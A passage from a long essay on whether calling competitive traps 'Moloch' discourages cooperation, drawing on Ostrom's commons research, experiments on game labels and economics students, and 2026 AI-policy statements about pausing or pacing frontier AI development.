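Her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* describes places where users did make rules. In 1517 the Swiss village of Törbel decided that nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for offenders. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about a hundred fishermen had quarrelled over the best places to set their nets. They listed the places and drew lots for them each September. Each boat moved one place east every day until January, then one place west each day, so that everyone had a turn at the good spots. Cheating was hard because the fisherman whose turn it was at a good spot would be there to defend it.

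Ostrom drew eight design principles from lasting arrangements for managing shared resources. The users know who may use the resource and where its boundaries are. Their rules suit local conditions, and most people bound by the rules can help change them. The people who watch for cheating are users or answer to users. Penalties start small and rise with repeated offences, and disputes go to somebody nearby who can settle them cheaply. The government accepts the users' right to organize, and large systems consist of smaller groups inside bigger ones. She also described failures, including other Turkish fisheries where no such rules had become established.

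In 1998, again in *Science*, Hardin acknowledged that his most serious mistake had been to leave out the word "unmanaged". With that correction, his argument no longer applies to the villages Ostrom described, which managed their commons. It still applies to the open ocean and the atmosphere, where no village meeting can control access.

### Promises in the laboratory

Field cases can mislead because villages that managed their pastures badly may have left few records. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested the assumption that people can't keep an agreement they are tempted to break unless an outsider enforces it. The title refers to Thomas Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are only words.

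In the main experiments, each of eight players had 25 tokens in every round. Each token kept out of the common fund earned a fixed 5 points. Each token in the fund earned 23 points, minus a quarter of a point for every token in the fund. The group did best with 36 tokens in the fund, where each earned 9 points more than it would have outside. But a player who then added one more token gained about 7.6 points and reduced the other seven players' combined earnings by about 7.9. If every player kept adding tokens as long as doing so raised their own earnings, the fund would reach 64 tokens and the group would earn only 39 per cent of the possible extra profit.

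Ostrom gives the average results, as percentages of the best possible extra profit.

| What the players could do | Yield | Yield after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | – |
| Talk once | 55% | – |
| Talk before every round | 73% | – |
| Fine each other, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then use fines that the experimenters imposed | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to adopt fines | 93% | 90% |

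Players who could only fine each other did so too often, and the cost left them worse off than players with no fines. Players who could only talk did much better, although nobody enforced their promises. Fines worked best in groups that had talked and then voted for them, where players broke the agreement only 4 per cent of the time. These groups may have done well partly because people who already expect to cooperate have less to fear from fines and so are more likely to vote for them.

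Players gained more from conversation than knowledge of what was best for the group. In another experiment, the researcher Robert Moir only announced the ideal total, and the effect disappeared after one round. Players needed to make each other promises, see most of them kept, and complain when someone broke one. Many of them kept their word despite a temptation similar to the one in Alexander's lake example, where talk should be useless because cheating is always more profitable.

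Players kept their agreements less often when they could gain more by cheating. When they had only 10 tokens each and talked before every round, they reached 99 per cent of the best result. Ostrom compares these players to farmers cutting a shared forest with handsaws, and players with 25 tokens to farmers with chainsaws. The result gives reason to worry that conversation will not restrain rivals with powerful technology.

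### Rules that stop at the border

A defender of the Moloch framing can accept all this and still be pessimistic. Alanya had about a hundred fishermen, Törbel was a village, and the laboratory groups had eight members who risked a few dollars for about an hour. Ostrom herself compares the players who could not talk, and who earned so little, to large unorganized groups using an international commons. She also notes that hardly any group governs itself without some outside law. Parliament, for example, could make the weavers' list compulsory.

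Equal players also agree more easily on shares. *Contracting and the Commons* compares Ostrom's work with that of the economist Gary Libecap and finds that success depends on who is in the group, what they know and how they divide the gains. American oil companies that drilled into the same underground field often knew they would recover more by running it jointly. They still failed to agree for years, because each thought it deserved a larger share for its own wells.

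Governments have these difficulties too, and they compete. A country that raises wages may lose factories to one that doesn't, and Alexander lists this race to the bottom among his traps. Lancashire shows that the danger is real. But its severity varies, because a government can also decide who sells in its market. If a foreign shirt is $1 cheaper because its maker pays lower wages, a $1 duty at the border removes that advantage. However, customers pay for the duty, and the foreign government may retaliate.

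Countries used trade in this way to protect the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the production of chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and its members agreed to restrict trade in them with countries that stayed out. Staying out was profitable for Mike on the lake, but here it meant losing customers and suppliers. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. It helped that few companies made the gases and that substitutes were being developed. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons had no such trade penalty, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it.

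Rivalry between states is therefore the hardest case for the critics, because a strong state can refuse to pay a fine, not because there are many players. Two superpowers can talk before every round, as the most successful players in the laboratory did, but there may be no next round in which to punish cheating. A fisherman who steals a good spot in Alanya gains one day's catch, and his neighbours can punish him the next day, but a state that secretly builds a decisive weapon may be beyond punishment by the time anyone finds out.

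No one has shown that this situation is permanent, and calling it a law of nature would still be wrong. But the critics' best examples depend on an authority with power over all the competitors. Parliament could bind every pottery in Staffordshire, and a government can bind the AI companies on its own territory in the same way. To constrain laboratories abroad, it needs a way to check what they do and something they want that it can withhold.

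## Whether telling people they are trapped makes them cooperate less

The players in Ostrom's laboratory cooperated more once they could talk. Critics who say that the Moloch framing closes off political options fear that telling people they are trapped makes them cooperate less. People who hear that everyone will cheat may cheat first, or may stop campaigning for a rule against cheating. They could also do one without the other. A fish farmer who hears about Moloch could switch off his filter and still sign a petition for compulsory filters. Researchers have learned a good deal about when people cheat, but less about when they give up on rules. None of the experiments described here used Alexander's essay or the word "Moloch", so they provide only indirect evidence about the criticism.

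### The name of the game

Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross published the best-known experiment on labels in 2004. Forty-eight male American college students played seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, which was called the "Wall Street Game" for some and the "Community Game" for others, with identical rules and payoffs. Cooperation was about 35 percentage points higher in the Community Game. Fellow students had picked the players for their reputations as likely or unlikely cooperators, but these reputations did not predict whether they would cooperate. The result was similar with 40 Israeli pilot trainees, who played either the "Bursa Game" ("bursa" means stock exchange) or the "Kommuna Game". The trainees' flight instructors did not expect the name to matter.

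A friendly name might make people kinder, make them want to look kind, or change only what they expect their partners to do. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, tried to separate these explanations with students in Stockholm, who played a single round for money. If both players cooperated, each earned 50 Swedish kronor, then about $7. If both refused, each earned 20. If only one refused, that player earned 80 and the other earned 5.

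In the first experiment, 448 students made decisions. When both players chose at the same time, 26.4 per cent cooperated in the "Stock Market Game" and 44.9 per cent in the "Community Game". Other students had a partner who knew nothing about the game, and a computer chose for that partner, cooperating as often as real players had under the same name. For these students, the name made almost no difference to cooperation (26.8 and 28.7 per cent).

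The second experiment, with 137 decision-makers, let the passive partner see the game and the other player's choice. The name had no effect this time, though it should have if people cooperate to impress their partners. In the third, 272 students played in turn, so the second player could respond to the first player's choice instead of guessing it. The researchers found that the name made no difference to how readily second players repaid cooperation, although a name that made people kinder should have made them readier to do so.

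They concluded that the name mainly changes expectations. A player might, for example, feel so bad about exploiting a cooperative partner that the 80 kronor are worth only 30 to her. She would then prefer to cooperate if her partner does (50 against 30) and to refuse if he refuses (20 against 5), so she should cooperate if she thinks he is more than 43 per cent likely to. In the experiment, about 26 per cent cooperated in the Stock Market Game and 45 per cent in the Community Game. If she guessed those rates correctly, she would refuse in the first and cooperate in the second, even though her feelings were the same in both.

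The computer complicates this explanation. It cooperated as often as people did, so a player should have treated both the same way. Mollerstrom, one of the four researchers, reprints the study in her doctoral thesis, where the team's preferred answer is that people are generous towards partners they believe to be generous, and a partner whose move comes from a computer has shown no generosity.

The evidence against a change in motives is also weaker than the totals suggest. The second and third experiments took place only at the Stockholm School of Economics. In the first experiment, the name had made a smaller difference there (20.7 against 34.6 per cent), which narrowly missed statistical significance. The third experiment had only about 68 first players and 68 second players under each name, too few to rule out an effect of that size. The researchers asked for a replication that would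 compare both kinds of game directly.

### Names that fail or backfire

*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) lists eleven experiments on labels, with mixed results. The largest difference, 35 points, came from the 48 American students. The difference was 18.5 points among Ellingsen's 448 participants and about 11 among the 204 in a study by Columbus and colleagues (2020). In *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, Eriksson and Strimling compared "Teamwork" with "Paying Taxes" among 528 people, and the list gives a difference of about 9 points, which was not statistically significant. The games differed, so these figures don't measure one effect that shrinks as samples grow, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on the 35-point result.

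The 2023 paper adds an experiment with 188 people in Zurich. In groups of four, each player received 20 points and could put any number of them into a common account, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each point contributed returned 0.4 points to every member, including the contributor. The experimenters called the game either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game". The name made no clear difference when players made a single decision. Over ten rounds, however, players contributed more in the Community Game than in the Wall Street Game, where contributions fell steeply. A name may therefore matter more when people keep reacting to what others did in the previous round.

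Some names have had the opposite effect from the one researchers expected. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), players contributed more in the "Wall Street" game, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for players' beliefs about each other. In an experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues, the name "Community" did not increase cooperation, apparently because the participants had a low opinion of their own community. The effect of "Moloch" may likewise depend on its associations. One listener may take it to mean that everybody is about to cheat, and another, as Boeree hopes, that everybody has found a common enemy.

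A name can have this effect only on people who would cooperate if others did, such as Fisher's lecturers. It would not change what a completely selfish farmer on Alexander's lake does.

### What economics students learn

A course in economics gives people much longer exposure to the idea that rivals will cheat. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, had students at Cornell University play a prisoner's dilemma for a few dollars. Players met in groups of three, got to know each other, and then chose in private whether to cooperate with each of the other two. In 267 games, economics majors defected 60.4 per cent of the time and other students 38.8 per cent. Some of the gap arose because more men study economics and men defected more often, but about 17 points remained after the researchers controlled for sex, age and the version of the game.

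Economics majors may have defected because they expected their partners to defect, but the researchers found signs that this could not explain the whole gap. When asked what they would do if they knew their partner would cooperate, 58 per cent of 31 students in an advanced economics course said they would defect, compared with 34 per cent of students from other fields.

In one version of the game, players could promise each other to cooperate, although nobody could enforce a promise or find out who had broken it. Economics majors defected 28.6 per cent of the time in this version and the others 25.9 per cent, compared with 71.8 and 47.3 per cent without promises. Whether the gap came from what economics had taught these students or from what had drawn them to it, it nearly disappeared when they could make promises.

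These comparisons can't show that the teaching caused the difference, because selfish people may be more likely to choose economics. To look for an effect of teaching, Frank and colleagues first compared students at different stages of their degrees. Students in other fields defected less in their last two years than in their first two (40.2 against 53.7 per cent), while the rates for economics majors were close (70.0 against 73.7). They also surveyed two introductory economics classes and an astronomy class in September and December, asking students how likely they and others were to return a lost envelope containing $100 or report a billing error in their own favour.

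One of the economics teachers stressed the prisoner's dilemma and how the need to survive works against cooperation, which is close to teaching the idea of Moloch. His students moved furthest towards dishonest or cynical answers, followed by the other economics class and then the astronomy class. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one class of each kind and measures what students said about imaginary situations.

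A test with real money gave the opposite result. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) left 64 stamped, addressed envelopes, each containing $10, in classrooms at George Washington University. Students returned 56 per cent of the envelopes left in economics classes and 31 per cent of those left in other classes.

Later researchers were better able to separate the effect of teaching from self-selection. At the University of Zurich, students decide every semester whether to give a few francs to two funds for other students. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier found that students of economics and business gave less often even before their first lecture, and that the gap did not grow as they studied. Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose (2011) studied donations at the University of Washington. Economics majors gave less whatever courses they had taken, which points to selection, but students from other fields gave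 less after taking economics, which points to teaching. Girardi and colleagues (2021) followed students through four courses in intermediate microeconomics and found no discernible effect on their selfishness or on how selfish they thought other people were.

The evidence that economics lectures make people selfish is weak. If months of lectures on self-interest have so little effect, one blog post about Moloch will probably not make its readers much less generous. It might still affect what they think governments can achieve, which most of these studies did not measure.

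### Theories that make themselves true

Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton argue more broadly in *Economics Language and Assumptions* (2005) that a theory of human behaviour can create the behaviour it predicts. This happens, they say, because people design institutions around the theory, come to expect others to act as it predicts, and adopt a language in which some alternatives never come up. For example, a manager who believes that employees work only when watched may install cameras. Employees who had worked hard out of loyalty resent the cameras and do the minimum, which the manager takes as proof.

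Ferraro and his co-authors argue that a theory can spread without being accurate, because people have stopped noticing that it is a theory. They were writing about management, but their argument fairly describes what critics mean when they say that the Moloch framing rules out options.

Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss replied in *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-Fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics* (2009) that human nature and objective reality limit what a theory can do, so a false theory will run into facts it cannot change. Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton answered in *How and Why Theories Matter* (2009) that, on this view, only theories that were already true could have influence, and self-fulfilling prophecies would be noise. They claimed that some theories can confirm themselves, not that all can.

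The history of option prices partly supports each side. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for the price of an option, a right to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. Traders in Chicago began to use it, and for years this moved prices closer to what it predicted. But its use did not prevent the stock market crash of October 1987. Afterward, traders charged more than the formula implied for protection against another sudden fall, and prices have not matched the formula as closely since.

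The effect of believing that the AI race is unstoppable would probably be limited in the same way. The belief could keep executives from proposing a joint slowdown and legislators from drafting one, but companies might still fear each other even if everyone stopped believing it.

### Making peace with the inevitable

People also tend to think better of things they believe they can't avoid. Shortly before the 2000 American presidential election, the psychologists Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave people different forecasts of the result and asked how desirable a victory by George W. Bush or Al Gore would be. People with strong political commitments rated a candidate's victory as more desirable when they thought it more likely, even if they supported the other party. Kay, Jimenez and Jost published the findings in 2002 as evidence that people rationalize an outcome before it happens.

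This would help to explain resignation about AI, but certainty seems to matter a great deal. Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons (2012) told people about a lower speed limit. Compared with people who heard nothing about whether it would take effect, those who read that it was definitely coming liked it more, and those who read that it would probably come, but might not, liked it less. They found the same pattern in a second experiment, on restricting mobile phones in cars. People seem to react against a restriction they might still escape, and to look for the good points of one they can't.

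By this reasoning, telling people that nothing can stop the AI race may lead them to accept it, while telling them that disaster is likely unless governments act may make them angrier. Most talk of Moloch falls between these two messages. The experiments also measured whether people approved of a policy, and a person can keep hating the AI race and still do nothing about it.

AI workers sometimes talk about their industry as if nobody could steer it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on interviews with 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. Many interviewees thought that ever larger systems were inevitable. One expected people to "keep pushing for the scale" and said it wasn't for him to judge whether that was good or bad. Interviewees consistently left the hard trade-offs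 to other people and institutions. But the sample was not representative, and the study did not measure the effects of talking this way.

Anthis and colleagues also suggest that people may take in only the first half of a warning. Investors may hear "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" as "superintelligence is coming", which is a reason to invest. Their best-known example is Sam Altman, who wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most persistent advocates of slowing AI down, had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. This danger differs from fatalism because listeners become more active in doing what the warning was meant to restrain.

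### When a trap is a reason for a rule

A defender of the Moloch framing can accept much of this evidence and still expect the framing to help politically. Someone who blames polluted lakes on payoffs rather than on bad farmers will see that asking the farmers to behave better fails, and will ask for a law instead.

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) observed a similar change in an experiment with 84 students. In each of 30 rounds, the students chose between a group whose members could fine one another and a group without fines, then decided how much to contribute to a common fund. At first only about a third chose the group with fines. Contributions in the other group collapsed, and by the end more than nine in ten students had chosen the group with fines. But these students had learned from losing money and could join a group that worked, while a reader of Alexander's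 essay gets only a description of the trap.

In six experiments, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) found that people were less willing to back a carbon tax when they could also choose a "nudge" that enrolled households in green energy unless they opted out. Telling people how little the nudge would achieve helped restore support for the tax. If false hope in easy remedies weakens support for binding rules, explaining why voluntary restraint fails might strengthen it. This is an inference from experiments on climate policy in which the tax was already an option. People who hear about Moloch without hearing about any law have no specific law to support instead.

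Laurin's speed-limit experiment is also encouraging for regulators, because the tendency that might lead people to accept an unstoppable race should lead them to accept an unavoidable law. In later field studies, Laurin (2018) found that San Franciscans viewed a ban on selling plastic water bottles more favorably just after it took effect than just before.

### An experiment that could decide

To test the critics' prediction against the defenders', researchers would need to measure cooperation and support for rules separately. They could use a small version of Alexander's lake in which five players start with $10 each. A filter costs its owner $3, and every missing filter costs each of the five players $1. A player who goes without a filter therefore gains $2, while the other four lose $1 each. Each player ends with $7 if all five have filters and $5 if none do.

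Each player decides whether to buy a filter and votes on a rule that would make filters compulsory. If the rule passed, each player would pay 50 cents for an inspector and end with $6.50. A player who cares only about money, and expects the others to go without filters, should refuse to buy one but vote for the rule. Players make both decisions, and guess what the others will do, before learning anything about anyone else's choices.

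Beforehand, each player would read one of five passages about AI companies, of equal length and assigned at random.

| Passage | What a comparison would show |
|---|---|
| A plain description of the companies and their products | The starting point for the other four |
| The companies are in a trap that none can leave alone | Whether the idea of a trap has an effect |
| The same trap, with the name Moloch | Whether the name adds anything |
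| The same again, with the law that protected the potteries' children | Whether an example of a remedy helps |
| The companies' leaders are greedy | Whether blaming people works differently |

If the critics are right, players who read the passages about a trap should be less likely to vote for the rule than players who read the plain description. If the defenders are right, they should be more likely to vote for it, even if they buy fewer filters. The players' guesses would show whether a passage had changed what they expected of each other.

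The experiment would need about 8,000 people, or nearly 1,600 for each passage, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in the cooperation rate from 50 to 55 per cent. With about 112 people in each group, as in Ellingsen's first experiment, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 19 percentage points or more.

Players give up little by voting in a game, so the researchers should also let them donate part of their earnings to a campaign for binding rules on AI, and ask them a month later whether they had done anything else. Even then, the results would describe only ordinary listeners. The executives who decide how fast the largest AI companies move are too few for such an experiment, and they may respond to the word differently.

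## What people who speak of Moloch have asked for in AI policy

Nobody can run that experiment on the executives and campaigners who matter most to AI policy, but what they have asked governments for is on the public record. If the Moloch framing closes off political options, we would expect the people who use it to have asked for little, or at least for less than others did.

### Five documents

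Max Tegmark, who speaks of Moloch in public, leads the Future of Life Institute, which lobbies on AI policy. He signed its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange this quickly. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. A few weeks later, Tegmark told Lex Fridman that people have no choice but to fall for Moloch's trick. He seems to have meant companies acting alone, since he had just asked governments to step in.

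His institute went further in March 2026 with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The signatories range from the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. They want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. They also want criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. That same month, the Future of Life Institute (2026) announced an advertising campaign of up to $8 million, which began in five states, including Iowa and Kentucky.

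Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees and senior executives at AI companies signed a statement in July called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and stresses that the signers wanted the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now.

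Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing AI development in an essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

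The last document is the accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

| Document | Regulation | Ownership | Labour | Link to the Moloch framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
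| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six-month pause, by government order if necessary; regulators, audits, liability | Nothing | A question about automating all jobs; institutions to cope with economic disruption | Tegmark signed it |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Ban on superintelligence until it is safe and publicly accepted; liability, criminal penalties | No monopolies or bailouts; widely shared benefits | Democratic support for changes to work; bargaining rights only in a union's supplement | A project of Tegmark's institute |
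| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Government help in preparing for a slowdown | Nothing | Nothing | Describes the trap without the name |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier", September 2026 | Evaluators, agreed limits, rules for all leading US companies, talks with China | Not among the three steps | Not among the three steps | Amodei had earlier called the money at stake a "trap" |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary controls and audits | None reported | None reported | None known |

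The two documents most closely tied to the word "Moloch" contain the strongest demands for regulation. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the framing makes regulation seem impossible, at least for Tegmark and his colleagues. But the word may not have made them bolder. Campaigners wrote those two documents, while the others were written or signed by people with jobs or shares in AI companies, who had reasons to ask for less whatever words they used.

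Alexander's associates are a second case. In 2025 he helped the AI Futures Project write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race between companies and countries ends badly. The group has since published a plan for an international slowdown, but its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with US regulation. This is a considerable change of emphasis from the 2014 essay, which ranked ordinary regulation well below a superintelligent gardener, although nothing shows that Alexander wrote the newer proposal.

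### Ownership and work

The critics have a stronger case on ownership and labour. None of the five documents proposes public ownership of the largest AI companies. The Declaration comes closest to the subject when it opposes monopolies, a position that departs from the logic of the trap. If more firms speed up the race, as in the University of Chicago model, someone who cared only about ending it would want fewer companies, perhaps a single one under public control. The signatories evidently worry about concentrated power too, which is reasonable, but they don't explain how to have many competitors without a race among them.

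The Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, supported the spirit of the Declaration but found gaps on labour. In a supplementary statement, it asked for stronger labour rights, more collective bargaining and a say for workers in research and development. It also warned against conceding "to the notion that AI adoption is inevitable." The "Stochastic Parrots" statement on the pause letter had made a similar point three years earlier.

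The coalition's makeup is a simpler explanation for the omission than the Moloch framing. A coalition that includes Bannon and 313 organizations probably can't agree on trade unions, and its drafters may have left out whatever half of the signatories would have refused. The people who speak of Moloch also don't avoid those who blame capitalism. Two weeks after its episode on Moloch, the Future of Life Institute released a podcast with Garrison Lovely about the "trillion-dollar AI race to replace us".

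Amodei makes his proposals about work in a different essay. According to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), a summary of what he published in June, he favours wage insurance, tax credits for employers who keep their staff, and long-term income support. He also wants outside testing of the most powerful models and wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases. The labour measures would compensate workers for what AI companies do to their jobs but, unlike the weavers' price list in Lancashire, would give them no power over how employers use the machines.

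The Declaration's organizers also published a poll of 1,004 likely voters. Eighty per cent preferred human control with strong oversight, while 10 per cent preferred fast and lightly regulated AI. Sixty-nine per cent wanted a ban on superintelligence until somebody proves it safe. Campaigners chose the questions, and the choice between human control and speed is a leading one. Even so, the public doesn't seem to have accepted the AI race. The published figures don't show whether the same voters thought a ban could happen, and Fisher's concern was with what people believe is possible.

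### Competition as a reason to carry on

The employees' letter describes a multipolar trap. The signers wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration." Leo Gao of OpenAI added that since nobody would stop alone, "to survive we must coordinate to slow down." A colleague who writes as viemccoy praised the letter for asking government to do what the laboratories couldn't do by themselves. (He also hopes for a "Multipolar galaxy" of many superintelligences, nearly the opposite of Alexander's gardener.) The twenty-six potteries of Staffordshire had reasoned the same way when they petitioned for a law.

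Most of their colleagues did not sign the letter. Mowshowitz quotes a rough count by Andrew Trask, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, which found that about one in ten people at Anthropic had signed, one in thirty at OpenAI, and one in fifty at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Some of the others may have disagreed with the letter or never seen it.

The same description of the trap can also justify continuing development until a law is passed. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

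A promise of this kind is weakest when the race is closest. Suppose two companies adopt it, and each counts four months as a significant lead. If one is six months ahead, it can stop for two months and still have a significant lead. If they are one month apart, neither has to stop, and each can cite the other as its reason without breaking its promise. Alexander's farmers left the Filter Pact because Mike wouldn't sign, and this promise lets a company keep going for a similar reason, that a close competitor hasn't stopped.

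Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the employees' letter in July, and in September he published the post that Couldry treats as a symptom of capitalism. He may be right that a company can't stay at the frontier without self-improving AI. But staying at the frontier is an aim, whereas Alexander's garment-maker is trying to avoid bankruptcy. For the cases to be alike, Pachocki would have to show that a company in second or third place could not survive, or that someone more dangerous would take its place.

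*The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, a New Republic article critical of the companies, supplies part of such a case. It lists what would follow if the companies' leaders tried to stop: employees would leave for competitors, valuations would fall, investors would sue and China would continue. It therefore concludes that "the system cannot allow it". A few paragraphs later, it criticizes the industry for encouraging a view in which "inevitability replaces politics". Critics of Silicon Valley can thus argue that nobody can stop, without mentioning Moloch, and they sometimes argue it more strongly than Alexander did.

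Amodei's writing moves between the two positions. In January he called the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Quartz reported that he called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei presents the slowness of legislatures as the difficulty, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. By September he was saying that regulating all the leading American companies would be the "most effective method of pacing", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*.

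Amodei still rejects a full pause. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes a follow-up, published around the beginning of December, in which Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first. This comes closer to ruling out an alternative than anything Tegmark has asked for, although Amodei gives reasons. The two judgements also need separate arguments, because a pause could be infeasible without being undesirable, or the reverse.

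Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he thinks an indefinite pause would be good if every relevant party joined it, or would oppose it even then. Mowshowitz credits this request to Scott Alexander, who popularized the term "Moloch." Alexander is therefore among those asking that nobody dismiss a pause merely because a single company can't manage it alone.

Amodei has also described competition spreading responsible practices. He tells new recruits to explain to the employers they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says that after a few such messages the other companies take much more interest in it. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a laboratory that offends them loses recruits. This fits the third restraint in Alexander's essay, that competitors often have to please somebody. But the need to please recruits protects only what they care about, and Mowshowitz objects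 that Anthropic itself has to race towards superintelligence to set the example.

### The rival abroad

Politicians who oppose regulating AI most often point to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls their position the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. As an example, Abiri quotes OpenAI, which told the American government in 2025 that China's Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, and his paper does not discuss Moloch.

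Other scholars had asked whether the United States and China were in an arms race. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that they are, and asks whether deregulation would help a country win. For that to happen, deregulation would have to produce a lasting lead, rules would have to slow innovation, and faster innovation would have to make the country safer. He denies all three. The gap in performance between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so a lead gained by lowering standards would soon disappear. Clear rules often help companies innovate by reducing uncertainty. And a country that drops its safeguards makes it easier for its enemies to obtain tools for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

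Abiri's argument changes what kind of problem this is. Suppose that dropping its safety rules gives a country extra speed worth 10 points but causes accidents that do 15 points of damage to it and another 15 to its rival. The country loses 5 points by deregulating, whatever its rival does, so deregulating is a mistake that better advice would be enough to correct. Now suppose the extra speed is worth 20. Each country gains 5 by dropping its own rules and loses 15 when the other does the same, so both end up 10 worse off. Better advice wouldn't help here, because each country already understands its position. They need an agreement. Abiri's title suggests the second situation, but his evidence and his conclusion that the only way to win is "not to play" fit the first.

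Some of his evidence is weaker than he makes it sound. His claim that environmental standards created Tesla and BYD is wrong, though Tesla earned a great deal by selling regulatory credits to other carmakers. The shrinking gap supports his argument only if a short lead can't be decisive. People who expect AI to improve itself very quickly think a lead of a few months might be decisive, so fast diffusion does little to reassure them.

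The gap has also changed since he wrote. In September 2026 the blogger Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies dominated the frontier and that China was too far behind to threaten them. Yet people still cite China as a reason not to slow down, whether because it is close enough to overtake the United States or because slowing down would waste a large lead. Their argument therefore doesn't really depend on the size of the gap. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei draws the more natural conclusion in his follow-up that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

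Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh attacks the story of an AI race in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which Abiri cites among works that challenge the race's zero-sum logic. Ó hÉigeartaigh signed the 2023 pause letter as executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so a person can take the danger of AI very seriously and still distrust talk of a race. The worry is presumably that a government that believes its rival is racing has a reason to race too, which then gives the rival the same reason.

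Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute have modelled the race between a leader and a laggard. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article, summarizes the model. The outcome depends on the distance between the two, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of the technology, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. These produce four situations:

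- In "Safe Harmony", both sides pause.
- In "Preemption", both race.
- In "Trust", each would rather pause but fears that the other will exploit it.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up.

Colleagues of the man who talks about Moloch have helped to build a model in which a race is only one of several possible outcomes. The article places Amodei's essay in the fourth situation, because he wants to slow American companies while restricting China's supply of advanced chips. In the model, however, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply doesn't make it stop. That finding must depend on the model's assumptions, since a laggard with no hope of catching up would also have less reason to try.

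Amodei suggests four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. The third is a "speed limit" on self-improving AI, for which he cites SALT, the missile talks between the superpowers, as a precedent. Satellites can count missiles, but nobody has yet built a device that can measure compliance with a speed limit on AI. According to the article, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the air but not underground, partly because they could detect only the tests in the air from a distance.

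The two governments showed little interest in any of this. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and according to Alberto, Beijing dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook". Neither response described the race as a tragedy that nobody wants. Trump, who liked his chances of winning, was the one closing off options in September 2026, if anyone was.

### What the companies stopped

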